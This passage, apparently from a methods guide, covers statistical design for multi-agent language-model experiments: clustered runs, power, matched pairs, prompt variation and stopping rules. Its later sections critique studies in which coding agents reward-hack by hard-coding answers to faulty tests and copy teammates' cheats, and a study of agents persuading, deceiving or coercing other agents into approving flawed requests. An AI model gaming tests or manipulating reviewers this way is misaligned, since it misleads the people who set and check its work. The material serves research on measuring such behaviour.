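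The study may have compared only three runs with three. It had three runs for each combination of model, number of anchors and game version. The formula includes all interactions between these factors, and the researchers name DeepSeek-V3 as the reference model. With the usual coding, the reported effect of an anchor on the trend applies only to DeepSeek-V3 in the reference version of the game, where three runs had one anchor and three had none. A permutation test on those six runs could not give a p value below 0.10.

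The full set of 108 runs contains much better evidence. The researchers could calculate a trend for each run and compare runs with and without anchors within each of the twelve combinations of model and game version. A permutation test would shuffle the anchor labels only within these combinations. With three runs against three, each combination allows 20 assignments of the labels, and all twelve together allow more than a quadrillion, so a consistent effect could easily produce a very small p value.

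Other tests in the study ignore the groups. To see whether anchors changed how agents reasoned, the researchers measured how far each agent's explanations shifted between the first and last rounds, and reported F(2, 969) = 1.45, p = 0.236. The 969 denominator degrees of freedom are the 972 ordinary agents minus the three conditions, so the test treats every agent as independent. The independent units are the 108 runs, so the figure should be 105.

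The tests on word use appear to go further and treat each reply as an independent observation. Words about self-interest appeared at rates of 1.31, 1.22 and 1.29 per 100 characters with zero, one and two anchors. These differences are tiny compared with the variation between replies, so the reported F of 37.7 requires about 3,200 observations per condition. That is roughly the number of single replies, with ten from each agent.

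Ignoring the groups usually makes p values too small, so it is unlikely to have hidden an effect on the agents' explanations. But the researchers conclude from the lack of a significant difference that agents had not internalised cooperation, and a non-significant result cannot show that by itself. They reach a similar conclusion from a final round with nine strangers, in which agents that had met anchors did not contribute significantly more than the others. According to Krishnamachari, a researcher who wants to claim that there is no difference needs to decide before the experiment how small a difference would count as none, and then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. A study that claims defection did not spread needs the same check.

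Another finding may partly result from how it was measured. The researchers took each agent's contribution and subtracted what it expected the others to contribute. The difference was lower in groups with anchors, which they interpret as free riding. But if ordinary agents give 50%, two anchors that give everything raise the average contribution of an agent's nine partners from 50% to 61%. An agent that correctly expected this and kept giving 50% would count as more of a free rider.

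The agents in this study also ran at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model give the same reply to the same prompt every time. If repeated runs were identical, three runs would contain no more information than one. In SocCogEval, three runs at temperature zero without conversations gave identical budget decisions. Small numerical differences on the provider's servers can still make runs differ, but a study shouldn't depend on that. It is better to vary something on purpose between runs, such as the personas or the wording of the prompt, and to use the same variations in every condition.

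### When no control group defects

With cooperative models, a researcher may run ten control groups and see no defection in any of them. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate need not be. If defection breaks out in a share p of all such groups, ten groups in a row stay free of it with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

Finding no defection in ten groups therefore implies, with 95% confidence, that defection occurs in at most about 26% of groups. A rate of 20% is still quite possible, since at that rate about one in nine ten-group experiments would show no defection.

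| Groups without any defection | Highest rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |

For larger numbers of groups, 3 divided by the number of groups is a good approximation.

The limit on the defection rate per move is a much smaller number than the limit per group, but it is no stricter. Ten groups of four agents that play twenty rounds make 800 moves, and zero defections in 800 independent moves rule out a rate above 0.37% per move. At that rate, a group that makes 80 moves has a 26% chance of at least one defection, which is the same as the limit per group. The limit per move also requires that all groups have the same rate. If most groups never defect and a few are prone to it, only the limit per group holds.

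Log odds are also undefined for any run without a defection, which is a problem for methods that use them. A common fix is to add half a defection and half a cooperative move to every run's counts. Thompson and colleagues found that this pulled the estimated effect strongly towards zero when groups were small and the outcome was rare.

If the outcome for each run is simply whether any ordinary agent defected, the permutation test becomes *Fisher's exact test*. Suppose none of ten control groups had a defection:

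| Planted groups with defection, out of 10 | Two-sided p value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.087 |
| 5 | 0.033 |

Even if no agent defects in any control group, ordinary agents have to defect in half of the planted groups before this test reaches the 5% level. Reducing each run to yes or no discards a lot of information, because a run with one defection counts the same as a run in which every agent defected. A permutation test on the defection rates keeps that difference, and the number of runs it needs depends on how large an effect the researcher wants to detect.

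## Planning groups, rounds and repetitions on a small budget

A researcher with money for a few thousand model calls can use them to run more groups, longer games or larger groups. Moves within a group resemble each other, so adding groups usually gives the most information.

Suppose each condition has a budget of 1,600 calls, agents defect in 30% of their moves, and the intraclass correlation is 0.3. The design effect then gives the standard error of the difference between two conditions, which is roughly how far chance alone moves it:

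| Runs per condition | Agents | Rounds | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 11.3 points |
| 20 | 4 | 20 | 8.1 points |
| 20 | 8 | 10 | 8.1 points |
| 40 | 4 | 10 | 5.8 points |
| 80 | 4 | 5 | 4.2 points |

Forty runs of 10 rounds give about half the standard error of ten runs of 40 rounds, for the same number of calls. They also cost less, because every prompt repeats the whole history. If the rules take 500 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) and each round adds 100, the prompts for one agent total 9,500 tokens in a 10-round run and 98,000 in a 40-round run.

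Games can also be too short. An ordinary agent can first react to a defector in round 2, and others can react to that agent in round 3, so a five-round game leaves a cascade little time to develop. For a group of four, about ten rounds is a reasonable compromise.

Rerunning the same set-up also has limits. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) followed 27 independent lineages, each a series of versions of a harness, the program around a language model. The smallest average improvement the study could detect was about 6.4 to 6.7 points. Unlimited reruns of every version would have lowered this only to about 5.9, because most of the variation was between lineages. This assumes that reruns of one version have a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the standard deviation were 8, unlimited reruns would lower the smallest detectable improvement to 2.1 points.

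Repeats can be worth running when replies to the same case vary a lot. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, 50 matched sets of cases with two repeats each (100 calls per condition) give the same 97% chance of finding a medium-sized effect as 36 sets with three repeats each (108 calls).

### How many runs

The *power* of a study is the chance that its test finds an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% significance level. To compare the averages of two equally large sets of runs, each condition needs about

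n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

Here SD is the standard deviation of the run averages within a condition, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With a standard deviation of 0.25, detecting a difference of 0.20 (20 percentage points) takes 15.7 × 0.0625 / 0.04 = 24.5, or about 25 runs per condition. The formula uses the normal distribution and is slightly optimistic for small samples, which is why the t test needs a little more:

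| Difference | Runs per condition, formula | Runs per condition, t test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.20 | 25 | 26 |
| 0.30 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.40 | 7 | 8 |

Halving the difference you want to detect quadruples the number of runs you need. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) shows the same pattern for agents' benchmark scores, where detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent and a 1-point improvement takes 36. But those scores typically had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points between runs. With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 2,450 runs per condition.

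The standard deviation usually comes from a few trial runs, which estimate it poorly. If eight trial runs give an estimate of 0.25, the true value could plausibly be from 0.17 to 0.51. Detecting a difference of 0.20 would then take between 11 and 102 runs per condition, so researchers should plan for a standard deviation above the estimate if their budget allows.

Trial runs are even less suitable for choosing the effect size. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) planned a comparison of two versions of a social simulation around the weakest of the effects on its three measures, which was about 0.9 standard deviations of the matched differences. For an effect of that size, 16 matched configurations give 80% power after correcting for three tests. If the true effect were 0.6 standard deviations, the same 16 configurations would give only about 40% power.

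It is safer to decide before the experiment what size of effect would matter. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026), a study of agents that fix software bugs, set this at 10 percentage points. The researchers used trial data to estimate how much results vary, but kept those data out of the final analysis. With 110 tasks and two repetitions each, the study had a 91% chance of detecting 10-point effects on both of its main outcomes, but only a 29% chance for 5-point effects.

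### Power by simulation

A standard deviation of 0.25 is often too low for cooperation games, because some groups cooperate throughout and others collapse completely. The planted defector may then mainly change how many groups collapse. In this invented example, it raises average defection from 30% to 50%:

| Ordinary agents' defection rate in a run | Control groups | Groups with a planted defector |
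|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% of runs | 40% of runs |
| 50% | 20% of runs | 20% of runs |
| 100% | 20% of runs | 40% of runs |

The difference is 20 points, as before, but the standard deviation is now about 0.42. With 25 runs per condition, the power is about 37%, and reaching 80% takes around 70 runs per condition.

Simulation gives the power for outcomes of any shape, without model calls:

1. Use trial runs to estimate how often control groups reach each outcome.
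2. Write down how these shares would change under the smallest effect that matters.
3. Draw the planned number of control runs and planted runs at random from the two sets of shares.
4. Apply the planned test and record whether it finds an effect.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 1,000 times. The share of repetitions that find an effect is the power.
6. Run the simulation again with the control shares in both conditions. The test should now find an effect in no more than about 5% of repetitions.

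Step 6 can expose a faulty analysis before the experiment starts. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), the simplest version of the main test gave a false positive in about 20% of simulated experiments with no trend.

The simulation also has to match the design. An earlier version of the power analysis in *AgentFairBench* simulated one call per case, although the experiment averaged two or three. The corrected figures were roughly twice as favourable. The opposite error is easy to make in repeated games. Simulating each move as an independent draw leaves out the differences between groups and makes the power look far too high.

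### Matching runs

Some differences between runs are known in advance, such as the prompt wording, the model version or the agents' personas. Researchers can remove much of this variation by *matching*. They set up pairs of runs that share these features and the same starting history, then add a planted defector to one run in each pair, chosen at random. They then analyze the difference between the two runs in each pair.

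The benefit depends on how strongly the two runs in a pair resemble each other. For a standard deviation of 0.25 and a difference of 0.20, 80% power takes:

| Correlation within pairs | Pairs | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 54 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 20 |

*Blocking* extends the idea to larger sets of runs. A block might contain all runs with one prompt wording, half of them with a planted defector. The researcher randomly chooses which runs in each block get the defector and runs both conditions during the same period.

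*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that a model's refusal rate on the same prompt shifted markedly between collection dates, perhaps because the provider had changed its safety filters. If both runs of a pair take place at the same time, such a change affects them equally.

Using the same random seed in both conditions helps if the seed determines something outside the model, such as which tasks appear. But it cannot keep two games alike for long, because the prompts differ after the planted defector's first move.

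### Prompt wording as a source of variation

Repeating a run at temperature zero may reproduce nearly the same game. At a higher temperature, repeats show how much games vary under one prompt, but they give little information about other prompts.

The effect of wording is hard to predict. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* re-examined a published result on the trolley problem, a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save several. For the same model, the result disappeared when the question was reworded without changing its meaning. In contrast, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) varied the prompts, scores and roles in two gambling tasks and a card-sorting task. GPT-4o's pattern of decisions stayed broadly the same across the 15 to 19 versions of each task.

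In the forum simulation of *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, replacing the agents' personas with neutral ones lowered the average toxicity of their posts by 46.7%. Changing the temperature from 0.6 to 0.3 or 0.9 had little effect. A researcher who had repeated the simulation only at different temperatures would have thought the result was stable.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) connects this problem to the *fixed-effect fallacy* in psychology, where researchers treat a small sample of test items as if it were the complete set. It would be the same mistake to treat one reply as everything a model might say to a prompt, or one prompt as every reasonable way to describe a game.

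Suppose the planted defector's effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the experiment has 20 unmatched runs per condition with a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error for the average effect over all such wordings is then:

| Prompt wordings | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 points |
| 5 | 9.1 points |
| 10 | 8.5 points |
| 20 | 8.2 points |

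Even with unlimited runs, a single wording would leave an error of 10 points. Most of the improvement comes from the first five wordings, and using them adds no calls because the researcher can divide the same runs among them.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), a study of how language models handle invented language rules, used three interchangeable prompts for nearly every rule and assigned them at random across 50 runs. With only 20 runs per condition, random assignment could easily give one wording to more planted groups than control groups, so it is better to use each wording the same number of times in both.

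The wordings should describe the same game. Changing the payoffs, the number of rounds or the agents' goal creates a different experiment, and its results may differ because of that change.

### One main outcome

A study of how defection spreads can measure the defection rate, the average contribution, the first defection, the number of converted agents and many other outcomes. If a researcher tests twelve independent outcomes at the 5% level and there is no real effect on any of them, the chance of at least one significant result is 46%.

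Before the main experiment, researchers should therefore choose one main outcome and write down how they will calculate it. They can report other outcomes as exploratory results. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* recommends preregistration, a public record of the plan, partly because researchers could otherwise try several prompts and report only those that gave the result they wanted.

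The same problem arises when a study covers several models and games. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. It makes each test less sensitive, so each comparison needs more runs. For a difference of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the formula above gives:

| Number of tests | Significance level for each | Runs per condition for each comparison |
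|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 33 |
| 12 | 0.0042 | 43 |
| 216 | 0.00023 | 64 |

With very few runs, a test corrected for multiple comparisons may be unable to detect any effect. A permutation test on five runs per condition cannot give a p value below 0.008, which is above the corrected significance threshold for twelve tests. A researcher asking whether defection spreads in general can combine all models and games in a single test and report the results for each model and game as descriptive only.

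### When to stop

Researchers often check results as runs come in, and may be tempted to stop once the difference becomes significant. Someone who plans 40 runs and tests after every eight has five chances to find a significant difference. If there is no real effect, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

The safest rule is to fix the number of runs in advance and test once. If stopping early could save a lot of money, the researcher can plan one test halfway and one at the end, each with a p value threshold of about 0.029.

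*When is Enough Enough?* (Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman, 2026) proposes a different rule for computer simulations, the Ω test. Researchers start with at least 30 runs, divide the variance of each outcome by its mean, and recalculate this ratio after every additional run. They stop adding runs once the ratio has changed by less than a chosen threshold, Ω, for a chosen number of consecutive runs.

Lofgren and colleagues designed the rule for simulations that can be repeated so many times that even a trivial difference eventually becomes significant. Small experiments with language models have the opposite problem, because the 30 starting runs may use up most of the budget. The estimated difference between conditions can also be imprecise even when the variance estimate is stable. If run averages settle at a standard deviation of 0.42, the difference has a standard error of about 11 percentage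 points with 30 runs per condition. The ratio is also undefined if no agent has defected, because the mean is then zero.

### What a non-significant result rules out

A non-significant result is informative only if the study could have detected an effect large enough to matter. With 20 unmatched runs per condition and a standard deviation of 0.25, the smallest difference a study has an 80% chance of detecting is 0.23. Such a study would probably miss a difference of 0.10, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that defection doesn't spread by that amount.

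*AgentFairBench* used twelve matched sets and three repeats, which gave its test a 92% chance of finding a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) but only a 48% chance of finding a medium one (0.5). It therefore treats non-significant results as evidence against large effects, but only weak evidence against medium ones.

After the experiment, the confidence interval is more useful than the planned power because it reflects how much the runs actually varied. If the interval for the defector's effect runs from −5 to 15 points, the data are as consistent with no spread as with a 10-point increase, but they are hard to reconcile with a 20-point increase.

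*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* shows how easily readers can misinterpret agreement. The researchers compared 30 simulated months of an online forum with 30 real ones and checked whether the 99% confidence intervals overlapped. The intervals for monthly users did overlap, with averages of 610 in the simulation and 591 in the forum. But monthly users in the real forum varied so much that a difference had to be about 111 users for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The researchers describe the overlaps as rough agreement.

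They also calculated that the study had 2% power to detect the difference they had observed in the number of users. This adds little, because a small observed difference always gives low power. The smallest difference the study could have detected is more informative.

Thirty runs give precise estimates only if the outcome varies little. The number of users had a standard deviation of 30 in the simulation and 170 in the real forum, so simulating more months would hardly have improved the comparison. Researchers should give groups with a planted defector a larger share of the runs if their results vary much more than those of control groups.

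### Two studies at opposite ends of the scale

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) used five runs per condition, with five agents in each run. Agents spend energy on every token they generate and earn it by answering exam questions. An agent that runs out becomes inactive until another donates energy. The prompt tells each agent to maximise its own energy in the competitive condition and the group's total energy in the cooperative condition.

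The two largest models each stayed active 5.2 rounds longer on average in the cooperative condition:

| Model | Competitive | Cooperative | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 ± 9.5 rounds | 19.2 ± 2.6 rounds | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 ± 1.6 rounds | 10.4 ± 1.7 rounds | 5.0 |

The difference is clear for Qwen3.5-9B but could easily be chance for Qwen3-8B, whose competitive runs varied widely. With this much variation, five runs per condition would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 of the game's 30 rounds, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

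Hansen and colleagues used the same five seeds in every condition, so the agents had the same questions to choose from. They report averages for each condition, but reporting the differences between conditions within each seed would have made better use of the matching. Even then, a two-sided permutation test on five pairs could not reach significance at the 5% level.

They acknowledge the low power and rely on patterns that recur across settings. For example, in five of six experiments, the agents chose hard questions more often in the cooperative condition. Even if the condition made no difference, at least five of six independent experiments would point in the same direction 22% of the time. These six shared seeds, so they were not fully independent.

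Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had far more data. One agent tried to win another agent's approval for a flawed request through persuasion, deception or coercion. The researchers tested 18 pairs of models and planned 100 runs per condition for each pair and scenario. Before the experiment, they simulated which effects they would have an 80% chance of detecting:

| Comparison | Runs | Detectable effect | After filtering |
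|---|---|---|---|
| One model pair, three scenarios | 600 | 13–14 points | 22 points |
| One model pair, one scenario | 200 | 24–25 points | None below 40 points |
| All pairs in one environment | 3,600–10,800 | 4–7 points | 5–10 points |
| All pairs in three environments | 21,600 | 2 points | 3 points |

The analysis of single pairs has low power partly because it corrects for 216 tests. The filtered analysis uses only runs in which the agents followed their instructions, including those on whether to attempt influence. The researchers expected 40 such runs per condition instead of 100. Filtering on what agents did can also make the two conditions less comparable, because random assignment no longer determines which runs remain.

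The pooled estimates are precise, but they cover only six scenarios. Persuasion raised approval by 27 points in code review, 16 in privacy review and 10 in a review of research methods. The 19-point average over all runs may therefore be a poor estimate of the effect in a new scenario.

More runs also can't correct a difference in how the program treats the conditions. In the three review environments, control runs ended at the second agent's first decision, while runs with an influence prompt continued after a rejection. Smith and colleagues point out that some of the increase in approval may come from these extra chances to approve.

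### A plan for 40 runs

Suppose a researcher has a budget of 2,000 model calls and wants to know whether one planted defector makes three ordinary agents defect more. The four players play a public goods game with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Each run lasts ten rounds, but the agents don't know which round is the last. They can't exchange messages.

| Use | Runs | Calls |
|---|---|---|
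| Trial runs with four ordinary agents | 8 | 320 |
| Control groups | 20 | 800 |
| Groups with a planted defector | 20 | 600 |
| Retries and replays of saved prompts | – | 280 |

The planted defector is a script and needs no model calls, so its groups cost a quarter less than the control groups.

The researcher uses the trial runs to check that the program can read the replies and that agents neither always cooperate nor always defect. They also give a rough estimate of the variation to use in a power simulation. The trial runs don't count towards the 40.

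The main experiment has 20 matched pairs of runs, four pairs for each of five prompt wordings. Both runs in a pair use the same model version, personas and settings, and take place at the same time. For each pair, the researcher randomly picks one seat and which of the two runs will have a scripted defector in it. An ordinary agent takes that seat in the other run.

All 40 runs use the same model. Dividing them among four models would leave five pairs for each, too few for a permutation test to find an effect in any single model.

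The main outcome is the share of the three other agents' moves in rounds 2 to 10 that contribute 5 tokens or fewer. Round 1 doesn't count because nobody has seen the defector play yet. Each run's 27 moves are combined into one defection rate. The effect is the average difference in this rate within pairs, with a 95% confidence interval.

To compute the p value, the researcher swaps the labels within pairs in every possible way. There are 2²⁰ ways, or about a million, so a computer can list them all.

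The effect that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting depends on the variation and the matching:

| Standard deviation of run averages | Correlation within pairs | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 17 points |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 20 points |
| 0.25 | 0 | 23 points |
| 0.42 | 0.3 | 33 points |

If the trial runs suggest that the last row applies, and a 20-point effect would matter, 40 runs are not enough. Adding rounds would help little, but the researcher could look for prompts or settings under which groups vary less, or save money for more runs.

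Under the written plan, if the program can't read an agent's reply after several retries, the researcher discards both runs of the pair, repeats them with the same wording and reports how often this happened in each condition. The researcher runs no statistical test until all 20 pairs are complete.

Before the first run, the researcher also writes down how to interpret the result, taking 20 points as the smallest effect that matters. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.30, the confidence interval extends 14 points to either side of the estimate:

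| Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 11 to 39 | The planted defector increased defection, but the size is uncertain |
| 10 points | −4 to 24 | The data fit both no effect and one that matters |
| 4 points | −10 to 18 | An increase of 20 points or more is unlikely |

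## Measuring the spread of cheating on tasks

Outside games, researchers mostly study misconduct in groups of agents through cheating on tasks, which AI researchers call *reward hacking*. Usually, an agent writes a program that passes an automatic test without doing what the task asks. This isn't defection in the strict sense, because it harms whoever set the task and not the other agents, who may even benefit. But measuring how it spreads requires the same baseline, control group and count of independent units as in a game, because agents sometimes cheat without having seen another agent do it.

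*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models. The paper is a November 2026 preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed. Most of the experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna.

### A task with a faulty test

Each agent gets a programming problem in which one of the tests expects a wrong answer, so correct code always fails that test. For example, the task might be to add two numbers, and the faulty test might expect 2 + 2 to equal 5. An honest agent submits correct code and fails the test, or stops and reports the fault. A cheating agent writes a line that returns 5 for that input. The instructions forbid writing code to fit a particular test in every condition.

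This makes cheating easier to define than a low contribution in a public goods game, because a program is very unlikely to pass the faulty test by accident. In most experiments, a detector flagged suspicious submissions, and language models that were not told the experimental condition checked every flagged submission and a random tenth of the rest. They confirmed 78% of the flags in the first experiment and, after Vaid revised the detector, at least 99% in the next six.

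Those percentages measure false alarms, not missed cheats. A submission counted as cheating only if the detector flagged it. If the detector caught copies of a familiar cheat more easily than new cheats, it would miss more cheats in the control conditions, and cheating would seem to spread more than it did.

Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 4 of 60 sessions, or 7%. With so few sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 16%.

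In the team conditions, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Most records labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Because of the faulty test, these records labelled cheats "accepted" and correct solutions "rejected".

### Changing one thing at a time

When Vaid put agents in teams of 4 and 16, 133 of 408 cheated in the first round. The record was still empty, so they could not have copied teammates. Vaid traced the increase to the statement, included only in the teams' instructions, that a submission counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. In a follow-up experiment, lone agents given this statement cheated in 30 of 68 cases, and team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

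That comparison changes two things, because one group worked alone and the other in teams. Results from the earlier experiments fill in the missing combinations:

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 4 of 60 (7%) | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| In a team, empty record | 4 of 68 (6%) | 133 of 408 (33%) |

Cheating is much more common with the sentence in both rows, while being in a team makes little difference. The four results come from three experiments with partly different problems, but those differences are unlikely to explain gaps of 27 and 37 percentage points.

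The sentence also changes how much cheating seems to spread. In a later experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 44% of cases when the record showed no cheater and in 96% when it showed one accepted cheat, a difference of 52 points. Compared with the 7% for lone agents, the difference would seem to be 89 points, but 37 of those would be there without any cheater in the record.

Vaid varied the label and the sentence separately to find out what in the record agents respond to. The last three rows below come from one experiment and the first two from others.

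| The record shows | Acceptance sentence | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| A cheat without a label | No | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| A cheat labelled accepted | No | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| A cheat without a label | Yes | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| A cheat labelled accepted | Yes | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The largest increase in the table comes from seeing the code of a teammate's cheat, though approval of the cheat also matters. Correct solutions always fail, and the cheat shows the agent a program that passes. Vaid acknowledges this explanation but emphasises approval, arguing that an accepted cheat signals what the group tolerates.

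The paper's odds ratios make the record's label on a cheat look more important than it is. The odds of agents copying a cheat were 22 times as high when the record marked it as accepted as when the record rejected it, left it unlabelled or marked it as reversed. Odds ratios are especially easy to misread when rates are this high. For example, a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. That is an odds ratio of about 11, but the first rate is only 1.4 times the second. The line also said that the cheating teammate had been penalised, so agents may have been reacting to the threat of a penalty.

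In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated after seeing one. Vaid takes this as evidence that rejection doesn't stop the spread. However, that experiment had no agents who worked without a cheat in view. In the other experiments, between 0% and 44% of agents with no cheat in view cheated, depending on the set-up, so it is unclear how much of the 34%, if any, was due to seeing the rejected cheats.

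Copying also depended on who wrote the cheat. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases and cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. In the same experiment, all 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied the identical cheat when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. A working cheat in the prompt was therefore enough to produce most of the copying, whether or not another agent had cheated.

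### More cheaters, other models and new problems

Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. The last column is a calculation of what would happen with three cheats if each had a separate chance of persuading the agent, as in the Reed-Frost model:

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats | Three cheats, if chances were separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | over 99% |
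| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 89% |

There is no sign of a threshold at two or three cheaters. One accepted cheat produces most of the increase in cheating, and each further one adds less than it would if every example had an independent chance of prompting the model to cheat. For GPT-5.6 Terra, this may be because the cheat is hard to adapt to some problems, or because the model recognises the rule violation on some problems and not on others. Showing it more cheats would then have little effect.

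In all 84 sessions where Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test and did not copy the cheat. If the sessions are independent, its true rate of copying is probably below 3.5%. But the sessions cover only 14 problems, with six sessions each. If the outcome depends mainly on the problem, the upper limit on its copying rate for new problems is about 19%.

To test whether cheating carries over, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. Both problems were in one conversation, so the agent's first solution was still in its prompt. Nearly all agents copy an accepted cheat, so most of the 70% had probably cheated on the first problem too. The difference may arise because agents that cheat once keep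 cheating, and seeing a teammate cheat may have mattered only because it led to the agent's own first cheat. Editing the agent's first solution in a saved prompt would test this.

When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −3 to 17 points, which is consistent with either no carry-over or a fair amount.

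### Separate sessions, teams and networks

In the experiments with planted records, each agent runs in a separate session and can't affect another agent's answer, so counting sessions is reasonable. Sessions on the same problem may still resemble each other, so Vaid compared the conditions within each problem. More sessions make the estimates for these problems more precise, but testing whether the effect holds beyond them requires more problems.

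Vaid pooled ten comparisons between agents that saw an accepted cheat and agents that worked alone or with an empty record. The main analysis gives an odds ratio of 119, with a 95% confidence interval from 72 to 197. Its random intercepts allow models and problems to differ in how often agents cheat, but not in how strongly agents respond to seeing a cheat. A second analysis, which allows the effect to vary between comparisons, gives an odds ratio of 63, below the first interval. It also drops any comparison in which nobody cheated in either condition, which excludes Claude Opus 5.5, the clearest case of a model that resists.

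Agents in live teams influence one another. In the later rounds of the team experiment, 94% of agents with an accepted cheat in their record cheated, compared with 4% of those with only honest work in their record. The unit of analysis is the team. The 408 agents formed 51 teams, assuming every problem had the same mix of team sizes.

The agents with only honest work in their records were also unusual. If agents cheat independently a third of the time, about 30% of those in teams of four have no cheating teammate in the first round, compared with only 0.2% of those in teams of 16. Most of the honest records must therefore come from small teams or from problems on which hardly anyone cheats. The planted records avoid this bias because the experimenter decides who sees cheating.

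The largest experiment had 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for several rounds and saw the unlabelled code that its six neighbours submitted in the previous round. In each network, one planted agent cheated every time, 64 planted agents submitted correct code, and the other 191 were ordinary agents.

The share of ordinary agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The 11% is about 21 of the 191 ordinary agents in each network. The planted cheater has only six neighbours, and code reaches only direct neighbours in one round, so at least 15 of the 21 hadn't seen the planted cheat. Those 15 or more either cheated unprompted or reacted to other agents who had, so cheating started in many places at once.

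Seeing honest code fail may have prompted some of the cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when the record was empty. All 12 networks had a planted cheater, so there is no control for how much cheating would have developed without one.

As evidence that cheating passed between neighbours, Vaid reports that agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases and those with none in 2%. However, the experimenter controlled only the planted agents. The other cheating neighbours were ordinary agents that may have cheated for the same reasons as the agents next to them, which is known as the reflection problem.

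Shared causes alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose that agents in half of the networks work on a problem where 40% of them cheat regardless of their neighbours, and agents in the other half work on one where 1% do. In the first half, 95% of agents have a cheating neighbour, compared with 6% in the second. Across all the networks, 38% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheat, compared with 3% of those without one, although no agent has influenced another. The round number could have a similar effect, because cheating and the number of cheating neighbours both rise over time.

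It would be safer to compare the planted cheater's neighbours in the next round with agents elsewhere in the same network. If the experimenter had chosen the planted cheater's position at random, any difference would have to come from the planted cheat or from chance. This comparison would cover at most 72 agents across the 12 networks.

The 12 networks account for 9,167 of the 20,111 agents in the paper's total, which counts each agent once per round. Comparisons between networks still have only 12 observations. Cheating reached 12% of agents when the honest planted agents posted warnings about the faulty test and 30% when they stayed silent. The paper gives 764 agents for each rate, which corresponds to four networks. An exact permutation test comparing four networks with four others can't give a p value below 0.029.

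Cheating also reached more agents in networks with random links (34%) than in networks where an agent's neighbours were connected to each other (26%). Banerjee and Moghaddas found the opposite for beliefs that agents adopt only after hearing them from several others. If one cheat is enough to persuade an agent to cheat, random links should help cheating spread further. But Vaid concedes the design had little power to detect a difference between the two kinds of network, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

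### What counts as transmission

An agent in these experiments sees a cheat on the same problem it has to solve. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), agents see cheats only on other problems, so they can't reuse an answer and have to adopt a technique instead.

Hu and colleagues trained two small models on coding problems with an easily fooled test program until the models learned to fool it. Ordinary agents then received three, five or ten passing solutions from one of these trained cheaters and tried to solve a new problem. A solution counted as a cheat only if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the weak test program and failed a stricter one. The researchers checked 400 solutions that met these criteria by hand, and all of them were cheats.

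The table shows how often some of the models cheated after seeing solutions from the more influential of the two trained cheaters:

| Model | Three solutions shown | Ten solutions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
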